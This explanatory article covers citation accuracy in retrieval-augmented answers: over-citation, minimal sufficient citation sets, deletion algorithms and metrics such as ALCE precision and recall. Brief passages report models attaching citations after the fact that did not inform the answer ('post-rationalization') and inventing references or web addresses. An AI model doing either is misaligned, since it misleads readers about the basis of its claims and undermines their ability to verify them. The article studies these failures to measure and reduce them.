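# Citation accuracy in retrieval-augmented answers: over-citation, minimal sufficient citation and fabricated references

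## How an answer gets its citations and how they go wrong

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents fetched by a search system, instead of relying only on what it learned in training. Many RAG systems also add citations, usually bracketed numbers, that link a sentence of the answer to the documents it is based on. If the citations are correct, a reader can check the answer without repeating the search. But an answer can have more or fewer citations than it needs, cite a document about something else, or name a source that does not exist.

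According to Cheng, Luo and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Facebook introduced RAG under that name in 2020, and research on it grew quickly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, that a standard RAG system does not produce references by itself. Its builder has to add a mechanism for them, so a system that retrieves well can still cite badly.

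### From question to cited answer

The process starts with a question and a collection of text, such as Wikipedia or a web crawl. Builders usually cut the collection into passages. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that many later papers reuse. It used passages of 100 words because short passages are easier for a person to check and more of them fit into the model's input. A retriever, a program that ranks passages by how well they match the question, returned the top 100 passages. Models in 2023 could only take short inputs, so most of the experiments gave them only the top three to five passages.

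Software then assembles the model's input, or prompt, from an instruction, the selected passages and the question. It gives each passage a title and a number, so the model can cite a passage by writing "[2]", which the software can turn into a link. Two systems may cite differently simply because their instructions differ. Gao and colleagues told the model to use only the search results, to cite between one and three documents in every sentence and, when several documents supported a sentence, to "only cite a minimum sufficient subset of the documents". The opening prompt in *VeriCite* (2025) also requires at least one passage per sentence, but it sets no upper limit and includes no instruction to cite a minimum subset.

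The model then writes its answer with the markers in place. Each citation is attached to a statement, meaning one sentence or one claim of the answer.

*A3* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models to cite, includes the question "How old was Maugham when he published The Moon and Sixpence?" Suppose the retriever returns five documents for this question, the last two made up for this example.

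- Document 1 is a biographical entry on the writer William Somerset Maugham, with his date of birth, 25 January 1874.
- Document 2 is an entry on the novel, with its date of first publication, 15 April 1919.
- Document 3 is an entry on his wife, the interior decorator Syrie Maugham.
- Document 4 gives his age at publication as 45.
- Document 5 also gives his age at publication as 45.

Maugham had turned 45 less than three months before the book came out. A good answer would be "Maugham was 45 when he published The Moon and Sixpence [1][2]."

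### When a document supports a sentence

The usual test of support is entailment. A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is. Documents 1 and 2 together entail that Maugham was 45, given a subtraction, but neither does alone. Documents 4 and 5 each entail it on their own, and document 3 is irrelevant. Any set of documents that entails the statement is sufficient, and a sufficient set is minimal if removing any document would make it insufficient.

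Entailment measures whether a document supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. If document 4 wrongly gave his age as 46, it would entail a false statement, but citing it for that statement would still be correct. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) adopts a short form of this test from earlier work, which requires the sentence "according to E, s" to be true for evidence E and statement s.

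Checking this by hand is slow, so researchers train models to predict whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. Gao and colleagues joined all the passages that a statement cited into one premise, used the statement as the hypothesis, and had an 11-billion-parameter model named TRUE return 1 or 0. Buchmann and Gurevych cite work in which the accuracy of such models fell to around 50% on complex cases. The Maugham sentence is a small example of such a case, since the model has to work out a time span from dates in two documents.

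### Three ways to attach a citation

The simplest way is to have the model write the citation markers along with the answer. Buchmann and Gurevych call this generative citation, and *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) calls it generation-time citation. A language model produces text from left to right, a word or part of a word at a time, so it writes "[1][2]" before the next sentence and cannot go back to change it in a single pass. This method is fast and needs no second step, but *C²-Cite* (2026) notes that it depends on how precisely the model follows the citation format in its prompt.

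A system can instead choose its evidence before it writes anything. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into three steps. The model first copies out the stretches of text that are relevant to the question. It then sorts them into groups, one for each planned sentence, and puts the groups in order. Finally, it writes each sentence using its group and the sentences already written, and cites that group. For the Maugham question, it would copy out the birth date and the publication date, group them, and write one sentence from both.

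The reader then has a phrase to check instead of a whole document. In tests of long answers with a Gemini model of the time, the cited text per sentence shrank from about 2,150 tokens (words or parts of words) to between 48 and 65. The share of sentences that an entailment model judged supported rose from 50% to between 79% and 89%, depending on the variant. In summaries of several documents, the cited text was also far shorter, but the supported share fell from 89% to between 73% and 80%. The method also needs several calls to the model, while generative citation needs one.

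In post-hoc citation, the model writes a draft without citations, and a further step then looks for a document to support each statement. Gao and colleagues tested a simple version in 2023. They had ChatGPT answer from memory, then cited the best match among 100 retrieved passages for each sentence. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the answers were nearly as correct as those written from passages (38.3 against 40.4 on their measure). But the cited passages fully supported only 26.7% of the statements, compared with 73.6% when the model was given the passages and cited them as it wrote. A passage can match a sentence in subject and wording without containing the fact the sentence states.

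Saxena and colleagues nevertheless recommend post-hoc citation for high-stakes uses. They compared four post-hoc and four generation-time methods on four datasets, nearly all with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Human raters found every claim properly backed in 78% of the post-hoc answers and 69% of the generation-time ones. Saxena and Gao's teams disagree less than they seem to, because they tested different post-hoc methods. In Gao and colleagues' 2023 experiment, a matching program looked for backing for sentences that the model had written without seeing any documents, whereas the most elaborate post-hoc method in the later comparison retrieved evidence repeatedly and verified the citations it attached. Both teams found that citation quality depended heavily on retrieval. The availability of good evidence probably matters more than when the citation is added.

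A cited document can support a sentence without having influenced it. A model that remembers Maugham's dates from training can write "45" and then add "[1][2]". Wallat and colleagues (2025) call this post-rationalization, and they found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this sense. It can badly mislead readers who want to know how the model reached its answer. It doesn't affect readers who only want to verify Maugham's age, because documents 1 and 2 support the sentence either way.

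### What can go wrong

Keep the sentence "Maugham was 45 when he published The Moon and Sixpence" and vary only its citations.

"[1][2][3]" is over-citation because documents 1 and 2 provide all the support, and document 3 is about a career in interior decoration. "[4][5]" is a milder case because both documents are relevant, but either would be enough on its own.

If the answer cites only "[1]", it under-cites, because the reader finds a birth date but still has to look for the publication date. The answer is still correct, which is why Buchmann and Gurevych distinguish citation failure (a valid answer with incomplete evidence) from response failure (an answer that no combination of the documents supports). Their example is a question about a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa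 on 28 March 2004. A model that gives the right date but cites only the report of the coup has left out the evidence that Kinshasa is the capital. All the models they tested had difficulty when an answer drew on several documents, and tended to cite too little.

Citing only "[3]" is a citation mismatch. The marker points to a real document, but that document contains nothing relevant to Maugham's age. A reader can discover this only by reading it.

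A fabricated reference cites a source that does not exist. For example, the answer might credit the age to a 1931 biography, *Maugham at Forty-Five*, with a publisher and page number, when no such book was ever written. This can hardly happen when the model writes only citation numbers and the software supplies the titles. The risk arises when the model writes the title or web address itself, even if it has real search results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models with web search still invented between 3% and 13% of their web addresses.

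Some fabricated references are partly real. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a reference as hallucinated if it looks plausible but no authoritative record matches all its essential details, such as title, authors, venue and year. By that rule, a reference to a real biography can count as hallucinated if it names the wrong author.

Researchers use "citation mismatch" to mean different things. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, use it narrowly. In answers with numbered markers and a reference list at the end, they counted a mismatch when a marker had no entry in the list or an entry had no marker in the text. If the list stops at 5, a "[6]" after the Maugham sentence would be a mismatch, but "[3]" would not, since document 3 is in the list.

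*FineRef* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a mismatch as a citation whose passage does not support the sentence, so "[3]" does count. It uses "irrelevance" for a passage that supports its sentence but has nothing to do with the question. For example, "Syrie Maugham was an interior decorator [3]" would be irrelevant in an answer about her husband's age. *Gaps or Hallucinations?* (2024), a study of machine-written legal analysis, uses "citation content mismatch" even more broadly, to include citations that do not exist and citations that the writer wrongly left out.

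Papers define citation mismatch differently, so their mismatch rates can't be compared without checking the definitions. The most practical definition covers both a citation marker with no matching reference entry and a marker whose document does not support the statement, because a reader who follows either one finds no support. Invented sources and missing citations need different remedies from mismatches, so each is better treated as a separate category.

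The definition also affects how hard the error is to detect. A short script can compare markers with a reference list, but finding unsupported sentences takes an entailment judge, and the results depend on how it is applied. Peng and colleagues score each cited passage against the sentence separately. Such a check could flag both citations in a valid "[1][2]", since neither document alone gives Maugham's age.

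### How a model learns from better and worse answers

Researchers also create errors like these on purpose for training. Wang and colleagues took answers with good citations and made them worse by randomly adding, removing or swapping citations. A good answer and its damaged copy form one item of preference data, which is a pair of answers to the same question with the better one labelled. More often, a human rater, or a language model used in place of one, chooses the label.

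The label records which answer was preferred but, as Hou and colleagues stress, generally not why. In the original version of the Maugham example, the preferred answer cites "[1][2]" and the rejected one cites "[1][2][3]". The rejected answer also changes the subject and gives Syrie Maugham's age as 40, though she was 39 by the dates in the documents. A model trained on that pair might learn to cite less, to stick to the question, or both.

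One way to use preference data is to train a reward model, which assigns a score to any answer. Training adjusts the scores so that preferred answers come out higher. In the common formulation, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the score. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. The language model then practises writing answers, and training pushes it towards those that score well. Any habit that raters favoured, including a bad one, can reach the language model by this route.

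Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Training measures these changes against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, which discourages the model from drifting too far. If the two Maugham answers were identical up to "[1][2]", the probabilities of their shared words would cancel out of the comparison. Training would then act only on the choice between ending the sentence there and adding "[3]".

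## Deciding which documents a sentence should cite

A sentence can have several correct citations. For example, a reader could check "Maugham was 45 when he published The Moon and Sixpence" using documents [1] and [2] together, [4] alone or [5] alone, and none of these citations includes an unnecessary document. A system therefore needs a rule for recognising correct citations and a quick way to find one.

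### What makes a set minimal

Let D be the set of retrieved documents and s the statement. For any subset S of D, let E(S) = 1 if the documents in S together entail s, and E(S) = 0 if they do not. Then S is sufficient when E(S) = 1, and minimal sufficient when

E(S) = 1, and E(S \ {d}) = 0 for every document d in S,

where S \ {d} means S with document d taken out.

The definition mentions removing only one document at a time, but it also rules out removing several together. Entailment is monotone, which means that a set of documents that entails a statement still entails it when another document is added. If a sufficient subset of S were missing several documents, you could add them back until only one document d was missing, and S \ {d} would still be sufficient, which the definition forbids. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (Rodler, 2020) lists many fields that need minimal sets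 with a monotone property, including fault diagnosis and recommender systems, so there are well-developed methods for finding them.

The five Maugham documents have 31 non-empty subsets. Of these, 26 are sufficient, but only {1,2}, {4} and {5} are minimal. A minimal set need not be the smallest, since {1,2} has two documents while {4} and {5} have one each. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification*, look for the smallest sets. Their algorithm tests single pieces of evidence, then pairs, and so on, and stops at the first size that gives full support. On the Maugham documents it would return {4} and {5} without testing {1,2}. But {1,2} could be the better citation, for instance if documents 1 and 2 are encyclopedia entries and document 4 is an anonymous web page.

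Data is harder to label when more than one group of citations is correct. Li and colleagues observe that annotators are good at finding one plausible group of evidence but seldom find every group, and that different annotators often choose different groups. Several earlier datasets merged the annotators' choices into one label. If three annotators chose "[1][2]", "[4]" and "[5]", the merged label would be "[1][2][4][5]", an over-citation that none of them proposed. Li and colleagues instead compare a predicted group with the reference group it most resembles.

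### Deleting documents one at a time

A simple procedure finds a minimal set:

1. Test whether all the documents together entail the statement. If they don't, no subset will either, and the system should change the sentence or leave it uncited.
2. Take out one document and test whether the rest still entail the statement.
3. If they do, leave the document out for good. If they don't, put it back.
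4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every document has had one turn.

The result depends on the order. Here are two runs on the Maugham documents, after the opening test.

| Test | Starting from document 1 | Starting from document 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2,3,4,5} is sufficient: drop 1 | {1,2,3,4} is sufficient: drop 5 |
| 2 | {3,4,5} is sufficient: drop 2 | {1,2,3} is sufficient: drop 4 |
| 3 | {4,5} is sufficient: drop 3 | {1,2} is sufficient: drop 3 |
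| 4 | {5} is sufficient: drop 4 | {1} is not: keep 2 |
| 5 | The empty set is not: keep 5 | {2} is not: keep 1 |
| Result | {5} | {1,2} |

The procedure ends at {1,2} only if it considers documents 4 and 5 before both 1 and 2. In a random order, that happens one time in six. Documents considered later are more likely to be kept, so a builder can leave the most trusted sources until last. Greedy procedures of this kind predate language models. *New Polynomial Classes for Logic-Based Abduction* (2011) credits one to a 1990 paper by Selman and Levesque, and notes that different orders can give different results, all of them valid.

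Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, use the same procedure to explain a classifier's predictions. Its great advantage is speed, because it needs only one entailment test per element, whereas finding the smallest set can take exponentially many. Five documents need five tests instead of as many as 31, and twenty need 20 instead of as many as 1,048,575. Li and colleagues concede that their own search for the smallest groups is too slow in the worst case for a production system.

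QuickXPlain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004, can be even faster. It splits the documents in half and tests whether it can discard one half entirely. If one document out of 16 is enough, QuickXPlain finds it in at most eight tests after the initial test, while one-by-one deletion takes 16. But if the statement needs all 16, QuickXPlain takes 30. Most sentences depend on only a few documents, so QuickXPlain should usually need fewer tests when the list is long.

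Each deleted document has to stay deleted during the next test. None of the five Maugham documents is individually necessary, because the other four always entail his age, so a system that tested each one against the full list and dropped the unnecessary ones would drop all five. *SelfCite*, a method for training models to cite, has a related problem. It treats a citation as necessary if removing the cited text stops the model from giving the same response, and as sufficient if the cited text alone preserves the response. "[4]" fails the first condition because the age is still available from document 5. "[1][4][5]" passes both, although document 1 is no use to a reader who already has document 4.

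Errors by the entailment judge can also make the citations wrong. If it wrongly accepts {1}, the procedure discards document 2 and the sentence under-cites. If it wrongly rejects {1,2}, the procedure keeps document 3 and the sentence over-cites. Erratic judgments also break monotonicity, so a set might contain a smaller sufficient set even when no single document can be removed. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem for explanations that only have to hold with a certain probability. In its experiments, one-by-one deletion still reached a truly minimal set most of the time.

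A builder could skip the tests and ask the model for a minimal set, as the ALCE prompt does. Li and colleagues tried this with Google's PaLM 2. On WiCE, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia, 46% of the groups it chose exactly matched an annotator's group, compared with 64% when they tested combinations explicitly. On SciFact, a dataset of biomedical claims, the figures were 24% and 59%. The model's mistake was usually choosing too much. PaLM 2 is old, and newer models may well follow the instruction better.

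### Should a citation be minimal?

The argument for minimality is that it saves the reader work. In a minimal set, every document that the reader opens contributes something.

Two experiments suggest that models do almost as well without the discarded evidence. Li and colleagues had PaLM 2 reconstruct claims from different selections of evidence. It did almost as well from their minimal groups, which averaged 40 words, as from the 172 words that the directly prompted model had selected. In *MiniVer-V*, Chen, Kong and Cai (2026) asked models to judge claims about 195 short videos as supported, refuted or undecidable. Their system adds evidence until the model considers it sufficient, then removes what is redundant. With Claude Sonnet 4, it scored 0.510 out of 1 using an average of 4.5 pieces of evidence, compared with 0.518 using 27.7 pieces, nearly all the evidence. This result held with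 GPT-5.5 but only partly with the open model Qwen2.5-72B. Both of Claude's scores are low, though, and 195 videos are too few to reveal a small difference. Neither experiment timed human readers.

The most serious objection to minimal citation is that a minimal set may rest on one page that is wrong. A reader who sees "[4][5]" learns that two sources agree, which is useful only if the sources are independent. An entailment judge can't detect whether document 5 copied document 4. Chen, Kong and Cai describe a video of a real flood with a claim that gives the wrong city and year. The footage and narration fit the claim, and only an outside news report can expose the error, so their system requires external evidence before it reaches a factual verdict.

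A stricter test of sufficiency can meet this objection without giving up minimality. Suppose a set counts as sufficient only if it contains two separate groups of documents that each entail the statement. The minimal sets for Maugham's age are then {4,5}, {1,2,4} and {1,2,5}. The new property is also monotone, so the deletion procedure still works, although each test takes more work. To find the separate groups, a system can run the ordinary procedure, set the surviving documents aside and run it again on the rest. *What made you do this?* (2018) uses backward selection in a similar way to collect several sufficient parts of a classifier's input. Repeated deletion misses groups that overlap. If {1,2} and {2,3} both supported a statement, setting aside {1,2} would remove document 2, which the other group also needs.

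When sources disagree, the sentence should state the disagreement and cite a source for each position. If a sixth document gave Maugham's age as 46, "Maugham was 45 [4]" would have a minimal citation, but readers would not learn that the sources conflict. Rewriting the sentence as "Sources give his age as 45 [4] or 46 [6]" makes both documents necessary, so the minimal set includes them without a special rule. Li and colleagues leave contradictions out of their formal treatment.

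Minimal citation is hardest to defend when citations serve as credit. Documents 4 and 5 contain the same fact, but only one publisher gets the link, and the order of deletion decides which. A system that deletes from the bottom of the search results upwards will favour the highest-ranked publisher. Search agents may already favour top results. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), an audit of how they distribute citations, the agents cited 85.1% of the documents they first saw in top position and 42.8% of those they first saw in fifth. Some of that gap probably reflects better documents at the top. Listing other agreeing sources below the answer would share the credit without giving the reader more to check beside each sentence.

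### How much of a document to cite

A minimal set of documents can still be a lot to read if each document is long. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the same two demands within the text by citing parts of sentences. In its example, the question is when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site. The sentence with the answer begins "Designated a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 1981" and goes on to threats such as pollution. Citing the whole sentence would include irrelevant material and still not identify the reef. The paper's annotation rules are to cut the part about threats, add the nearest earlier clause that names the reef, and choose fragments that read naturally, which rules out highlighting only "1981".

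The team annotated 800 examples by hand from three question-answering datasets. The right citation was a whole sentence in 120 of them, part of a sentence in 280, and several separate fragments in 400. To get more training data, they had models such as DeepSeek-R1 write new questions and answers with exact supporting excerpts. They then fine-tuned a small Llama model on the hand-annotated examples to score the generated ones for accuracy, length and readability, and kept only the high scorers as fine-grained training data.

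After training, the overlap between the words Qwen2.5-7B cited and those the annotators had marked rose from 0.46 to 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.40 to 0.65, compared with 0.53 for LongCite, a version of the same model trained to cite whole sentences. The generated data contributed little to these gains. In the team's comparison, 500 hand-annotated examples brought Qwen to 0.73, and expanding the training set to 1,000 raised it only to 0.77.

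Word overlap can also penalize a correct citation when a statement has several minimal citations. Chen and colleagues describe a passage in which two sentences each identify Dispur as the capital of Assam. LongCite cited both, and their model cited one. If the annotator had marked the other sentence, their model's citation would have scored badly despite being correct. RAG-Ex, which removes one sentence at a time to see whether the answer changes, struggled here because whichever sentence it removed, the other still supported the answer. The same problem made every Maugham document look unnecessary.

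Citing several sentences together can be better than citing a single sentence. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided documents into chunks of 1 to 32 sentences and had four models of 8 to 120 billion parameters cite the chunks. They compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text. The best chunk size was usually four to eight sentences and never one. Moving to the best size improved the citation score by 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%, and hardly affected whether the answers were correct. Part of the gain comes from a lenient rule that counts a chunk as relevant if any of it is. But the score for full support, which that rule doesn't affect, also tended to peak below the largest chunk size.

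Sentence-level citation can produce many citations per statement instead of the one well-chosen sentence that builders find appealing. In one group of statements that Wang and colleagues examined, the models cited about nine sentences per statement, and only 30% to 39% of those were relevant. Unlike the models that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned, these had no special training in citing short excerpts. Both sets of results are evidence against always using the sentence as the unit of citation, since a sentence often depends on a neighbour that names its subject. A builder without a specially trained model would do better to choose a chunk size for each type of task. When Wang and colleagues chose chunk sizes this way using half of their questions and applied them to the other half, the citation score rose by 23% on average.

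The answer's sentences can also be divided into parts that are cited separately. In *Verifiable Generation with Subsentence-Level Fine-Grained Citations*, Cao and Wang built a dataset of 10,000 Wikipedia paragraphs whose citations show which part of a sentence each source supports. In "Maugham was 45 [4] when he published the novel in April 1919 [2]", each half has its own minimal set of citations, so the reader can see which document supports which fact.

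### Which sentences need a citation at all

The prompts in ALCE and *VeriCite* require a citation in every sentence. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) investigated which sentences people most want cited. They took 6,000 Wikipedia sentences that editors had flagged for problems and sorted them into eight categories: missing information, copied errors, doubtful claims, vague wording, one-sided views, medical content, jargon and unclear text. They paired sentences from different categories, and 402 people chose which of the two needed a citation more. The researchers removed faulty items, which left 2,596 pairs, and then had eleven models make the same comparisons.

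People chose medical sentences most consistently, for example picking them over vague ones in 76% of comparisons. The best model, DeepSeek, agreed with the human choice 62.7% of the time, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did so about 61% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Only one person judged each pair, so how often two people would agree is unknown, and the models may be closer to that rate than these figures suggest.

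The models differed most from people on sentences that Wikipedia editors had tagged "citation needed". People chose these 58.7% of the time and Llama 70B chose them 74.8% of the time, a relative increase of 27%. Ando and Harada suspect that the models learned this from Wikipedia text in their training data, which is plausible. But experienced editors had flagged those sentences for lacking a source, so the models' choices agreed with the editors more often than the raters' choices did. Whether the difference is a mistake depends on whether the system should follow the editors or the raters.

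Some models also undervalued sentences containing numbers. People chose these sentences 61.9% of the time and Mistral Small 48.0%, a relative shortfall of 23%, although GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 came within 2% of the human rate. Llama 70B chose sentences with personal names 20% less often than people did, but people hardly favoured those sentences themselves, choosing them 51.7% of the time. The evidence for prioritising medical claims and numbers is much stronger. Even so, a forced choice between two sentences can only rank them, so a builder still has to decide how far down the ranking to cite.

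Ando and Harada then used DPO to train five models on about half of the pairs. On the remaining pairs, agreement with people rose by an average of 5.8% in relative terms. It rose by 11.8% for Llama 1B, which had started at chance, 9.7% for Mistral Large and 9.1% for Llama 3B, but fell by 0.2% for Mistral Small and 1.6% for Llama 70B. The researchers conclude that DPO can weaken the influence of Wikipedia's tags, but they report only overall agreement after training. Agreement also fell the most for Llama 70B, the model that had most over-selected "citation needed" sentences.

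## Scoring whether citations support the text

Developers need to know whether a new prompt or a retrained model improves citations, but checking thousands of them by hand is too slow. For ALCE, Gao and colleagues defined two automatic scores that many later benchmarks reuse or adapt. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited documents fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support.

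### How ALCE computes the two scores

Let C be the set of documents that a statement cites. As before, E(S) is 1 if the documents in S together entail the statement and 0 if they don't, but here the verdict comes from an automatic judge, the entailment model TRUE. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Split the answer into statements. ALCE treats each sentence as one statement.
2. Give a statement a recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and E(C) = 1. Otherwise give it 0.
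3. If the statement's recall is 0, give every one of its citations a precision of 0.
4. If its recall is 1, test each citation c. The citation is irrelevant if E({c}) = 0 and E(C \ {c}) = 1, meaning that it doesn't support the statement alone and the other citations support it without c. Give irrelevant citations a precision of 0 and all others 1.
5. Average recall over the statements and precision over the citations.

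Step 3 is needed because the test in step 4 only works for supported statements. If the Maugham sentence cited only "[3]", document 3 would fail to support it, but so would the empty set left after removing document 3. The citation therefore wouldn't count as irrelevant, and without step 3 it would score 1. Because of step 3, low precision doesn't always mean over-citation. Citing only "[1]" also gets a precision of 0, although document 1 is half of the evidence.

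Here is how the rule scores four ways of citing "Maugham was 45 when he published The Moon and Sixpence", all with a recall of 1:

- "[1][2]" has a precision of 1. Neither document is enough alone, but removing either one breaks the support.
- "[1][2][3]" has a precision of 2/3. Document 3 adds nothing, and documents 1 and 2 support the sentence without it.
- "[1][2][3][4]" has a precision of 1/4. Document 4 gives the age directly, so the sentence keeps its support when document 1, 2 or 3 goes, and all three count as irrelevant.
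- "[4][5]" has a precision of 1. Each document supports the sentence alone, so neither can be irrelevant, although one would do.

Precision therefore does not measure minimality. Gao and colleagues intended this, because writers often cite redundant sources for credibility and readers may want several for a critical claim such as medical advice. That reasoning explains the score for "[4][5]" but not why adding the best source lowers the score from 2/3 to 1/4. The benchmark allows at most three citations per statement, so the four-citation case can't arise there, but "[1][2][4]" scores only 1/3 for the same reason.

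### Counting surplus citations

A builder who wants to know how many citations are unnecessary can count them directly. For a supported statement, let

surplus = |C| − min { |S| : S ⊆ C and E(S) = 1 },

where |C| is the number of cited documents. This is the largest number of citations that the system could delete without losing support. It is 0 for "[1][2]", 1 for both "[1][2][3]" and "[4][5]", and 3 for "[1][2][3][4]". The minimum covers only the documents that the statement cites. If it covered everything retrieved, "[1][2]" would have a surplus of 1 merely because document 4 exists.

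Surplus is undefined for unsupported statements, so it should be reported alongside recall. A model that attached one random document to each sentence would have no surplus but very low recall. Under the stricter test, which requires two separate supporting groups, "[4][5]" has no surplus.

Many papers instead combine precision P and recall R into one number, the harmonic mean, which *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) writes out as

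F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

For "[1][2][3]" this gives 0.8. F1 is convenient for ranking systems but poor for diagnosing them. A system with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.6 probably over-cites, while one with a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.9 probably leaves many sentences uncited. Both have an F1 of 0.72.

A benchmark's precision score also depends on how it averages citations. Suppose one sentence cites "[4]", another cites "[1][2][3][4]", and only one citation in each counts as precise. ALCE averages over all five citations and gives 2/5, because the second sentence supplies four of them. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of scientific reports that averages within each claim first, which would give 5/8 for the same citation scores.

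### Giving credit for useful extra citations

Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* that ALCE penalizes answers too heavily for extra citations and for sentences that need no citation. They changed how both are scored.

Their recall leaves out a sentence if it has no citation and the retrieved documents, taken together, don't support it. If D is the full set of retrieved documents, the average covers only the statements with

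C ≠ ∅ or E(D) = 1.

The revised recall exempts announcements of what the answer will cover next and common knowledge, such as that people can't fly. But it also exempts invented claims. If the model added "He wrote it in six weeks" without a citation, and no document mentioned this, the sentence would lower the answer's score under ALCE but wouldn't affect the revised recall. A builder who uses the revised recall needs a separate count of uncited factual claims.

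For precision, Qian and colleagues redefined relevance. A citation c is relevant if it satisfies either condition:

(a) E({c}) = 1, or

(b) there is a set C′ ⊆ C \ {c} with E(C′) = 0 and E(C′ ∪ {c}) = 1.

The document c either supports the statement alone or completes a group C′ that was insufficient without it. If entailment is monotone, this means c belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set within C. Any minimal sufficient set inside C′ ∪ {c} must contain c, because C′ alone isn't sufficient. Conversely, removing c from a minimal sufficient set that contains it leaves an insufficient group that c completes.

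The paper's printed formula omits the condition E(C′) = 0, although the text requires it. Without that condition, document 3 would count as relevant in "[3][4]", because documents 3 and 4 together support the sentence. The table uses the full definition.

| Citations | Recall | ALCE precision | Revised precision | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "[1][2]" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "[1][2][3]" | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
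| "[1][2][3][4]" | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |
| "[4][5]" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "[1]" | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The revised rule also works when two citations provide the same partial evidence. Suppose the sentence cites documents 1 and 2 plus another biography with the same date of birth. ALCE counts neither biography as correct, because either can be removed if the other stays, so precision is 1/3. Under the revised rule, all three citations count and precision is 1. Gao and colleagues describe an earlier rule for human raters that would also accept all three, but it requires recognizing partial support, which ChatGPT did poorly when they tried it in 2023. The revised rule needs only yes-or-no verdicts, though it may need one for every subset of the citations.

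On ELI5, a set of mostly how and why questions, the new definitions raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's precision from 24.9% to 47.2% and its recall from 23.3% to 25.0%. But on another dataset, WebGLM-QA, precision fell by 4 to 8 points for all six models that Qian and colleagues had fine-tuned. The written definition can't lower precision, because every citation that passes ALCE's test also passes the new one, so the evaluation code probably applied a somewhat different rule. For instance, if it required C′ to be smaller than C \ {c}, it would have rejected both citations in "[1][2]". Anyone adopting the metric should implement it from the definition and check it on a few cases like those in the table.

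Qian and colleagues report both versions of precision and leave open whether concise or comprehensive citation is better. The revised version measures whether each citation could help a reader, and surplus measures how many citations the reader could do without.

### How often the judge is right

All these scores depend on the judge's verdicts. Gao and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with human ratings of answers to 100 questions from ASQA and 100 from ELI5. The judge matched the raters on 85.1% of recall verdicts and 77.6% of precision verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision.

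The overall scores were much closer than those figures suggest. On ASQA, the raters gave ChatGPT a recall of 74.7% and the judge gave it 75.3%, because the judge's errors largely cancelled out. The judge flagged 82.3% of the insufficiently cited statements, and 84.2% of its flags were correct, so the number it flagged was about 98% of the true number (0.823 / 0.842). For irrelevant citations, the corresponding figures were 75.6% and 66.1%, so it flagged about 14% too many. About a third of those flags were wrong, so using them to delete citations automatically would be risky.

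The judge's errors stop cancelling out when a system uses the judge to select its answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On ASQA, this raised recall by 8.6 points when scored by the judge but only 4.6 when scored by human raters. On ELI5, the gains were closer, at 10.2 and 8.9 points. An evaluation should therefore use human raters or a different judge from the one used to select the answers or train the system.

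An entailment model is also given little context. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "It establishes the concept of inertia", where "it" can't be identified without the previous sentence. The entailment score also doesn't reflect whether a better source was available, so a science-fiction script that explains inertia scores as well as a physics textbook.

To find out what people value in citations, Xu and colleagues had annotators examine 1,200 answers from four models, with each answer based on ten retrieved passages. The annotators traced 87% of statements to the passages. They excluded the rest, which repeated the question, followed from earlier sentences or came from the model's own knowledge. For the remaining statements, they marked which citations to keep, delete or add, and then rated the citations from 1 to 5. They deleted redundant citations in 4.5% of these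 decisions and added missing evidence in 11.3%. Ratings also fell more when a source was missing or a better one was available than when a citation needed deleting, though the team had told annotators how to weigh the different errors.

CiteEval-Auto, the automatic version, uses GPT-4o as the judge. The model first identifies where each statement came from, with the citations hidden to avoid influencing the result. It then proposes citation edits and rates the citations. A linear formula with weights fitted to human ratings adds up the edits to give a second rating, and the final score blends the two. For whole answers, its correlation with the human ratings was 0.668, compared with 0.219 for F1 from the older entailment method.

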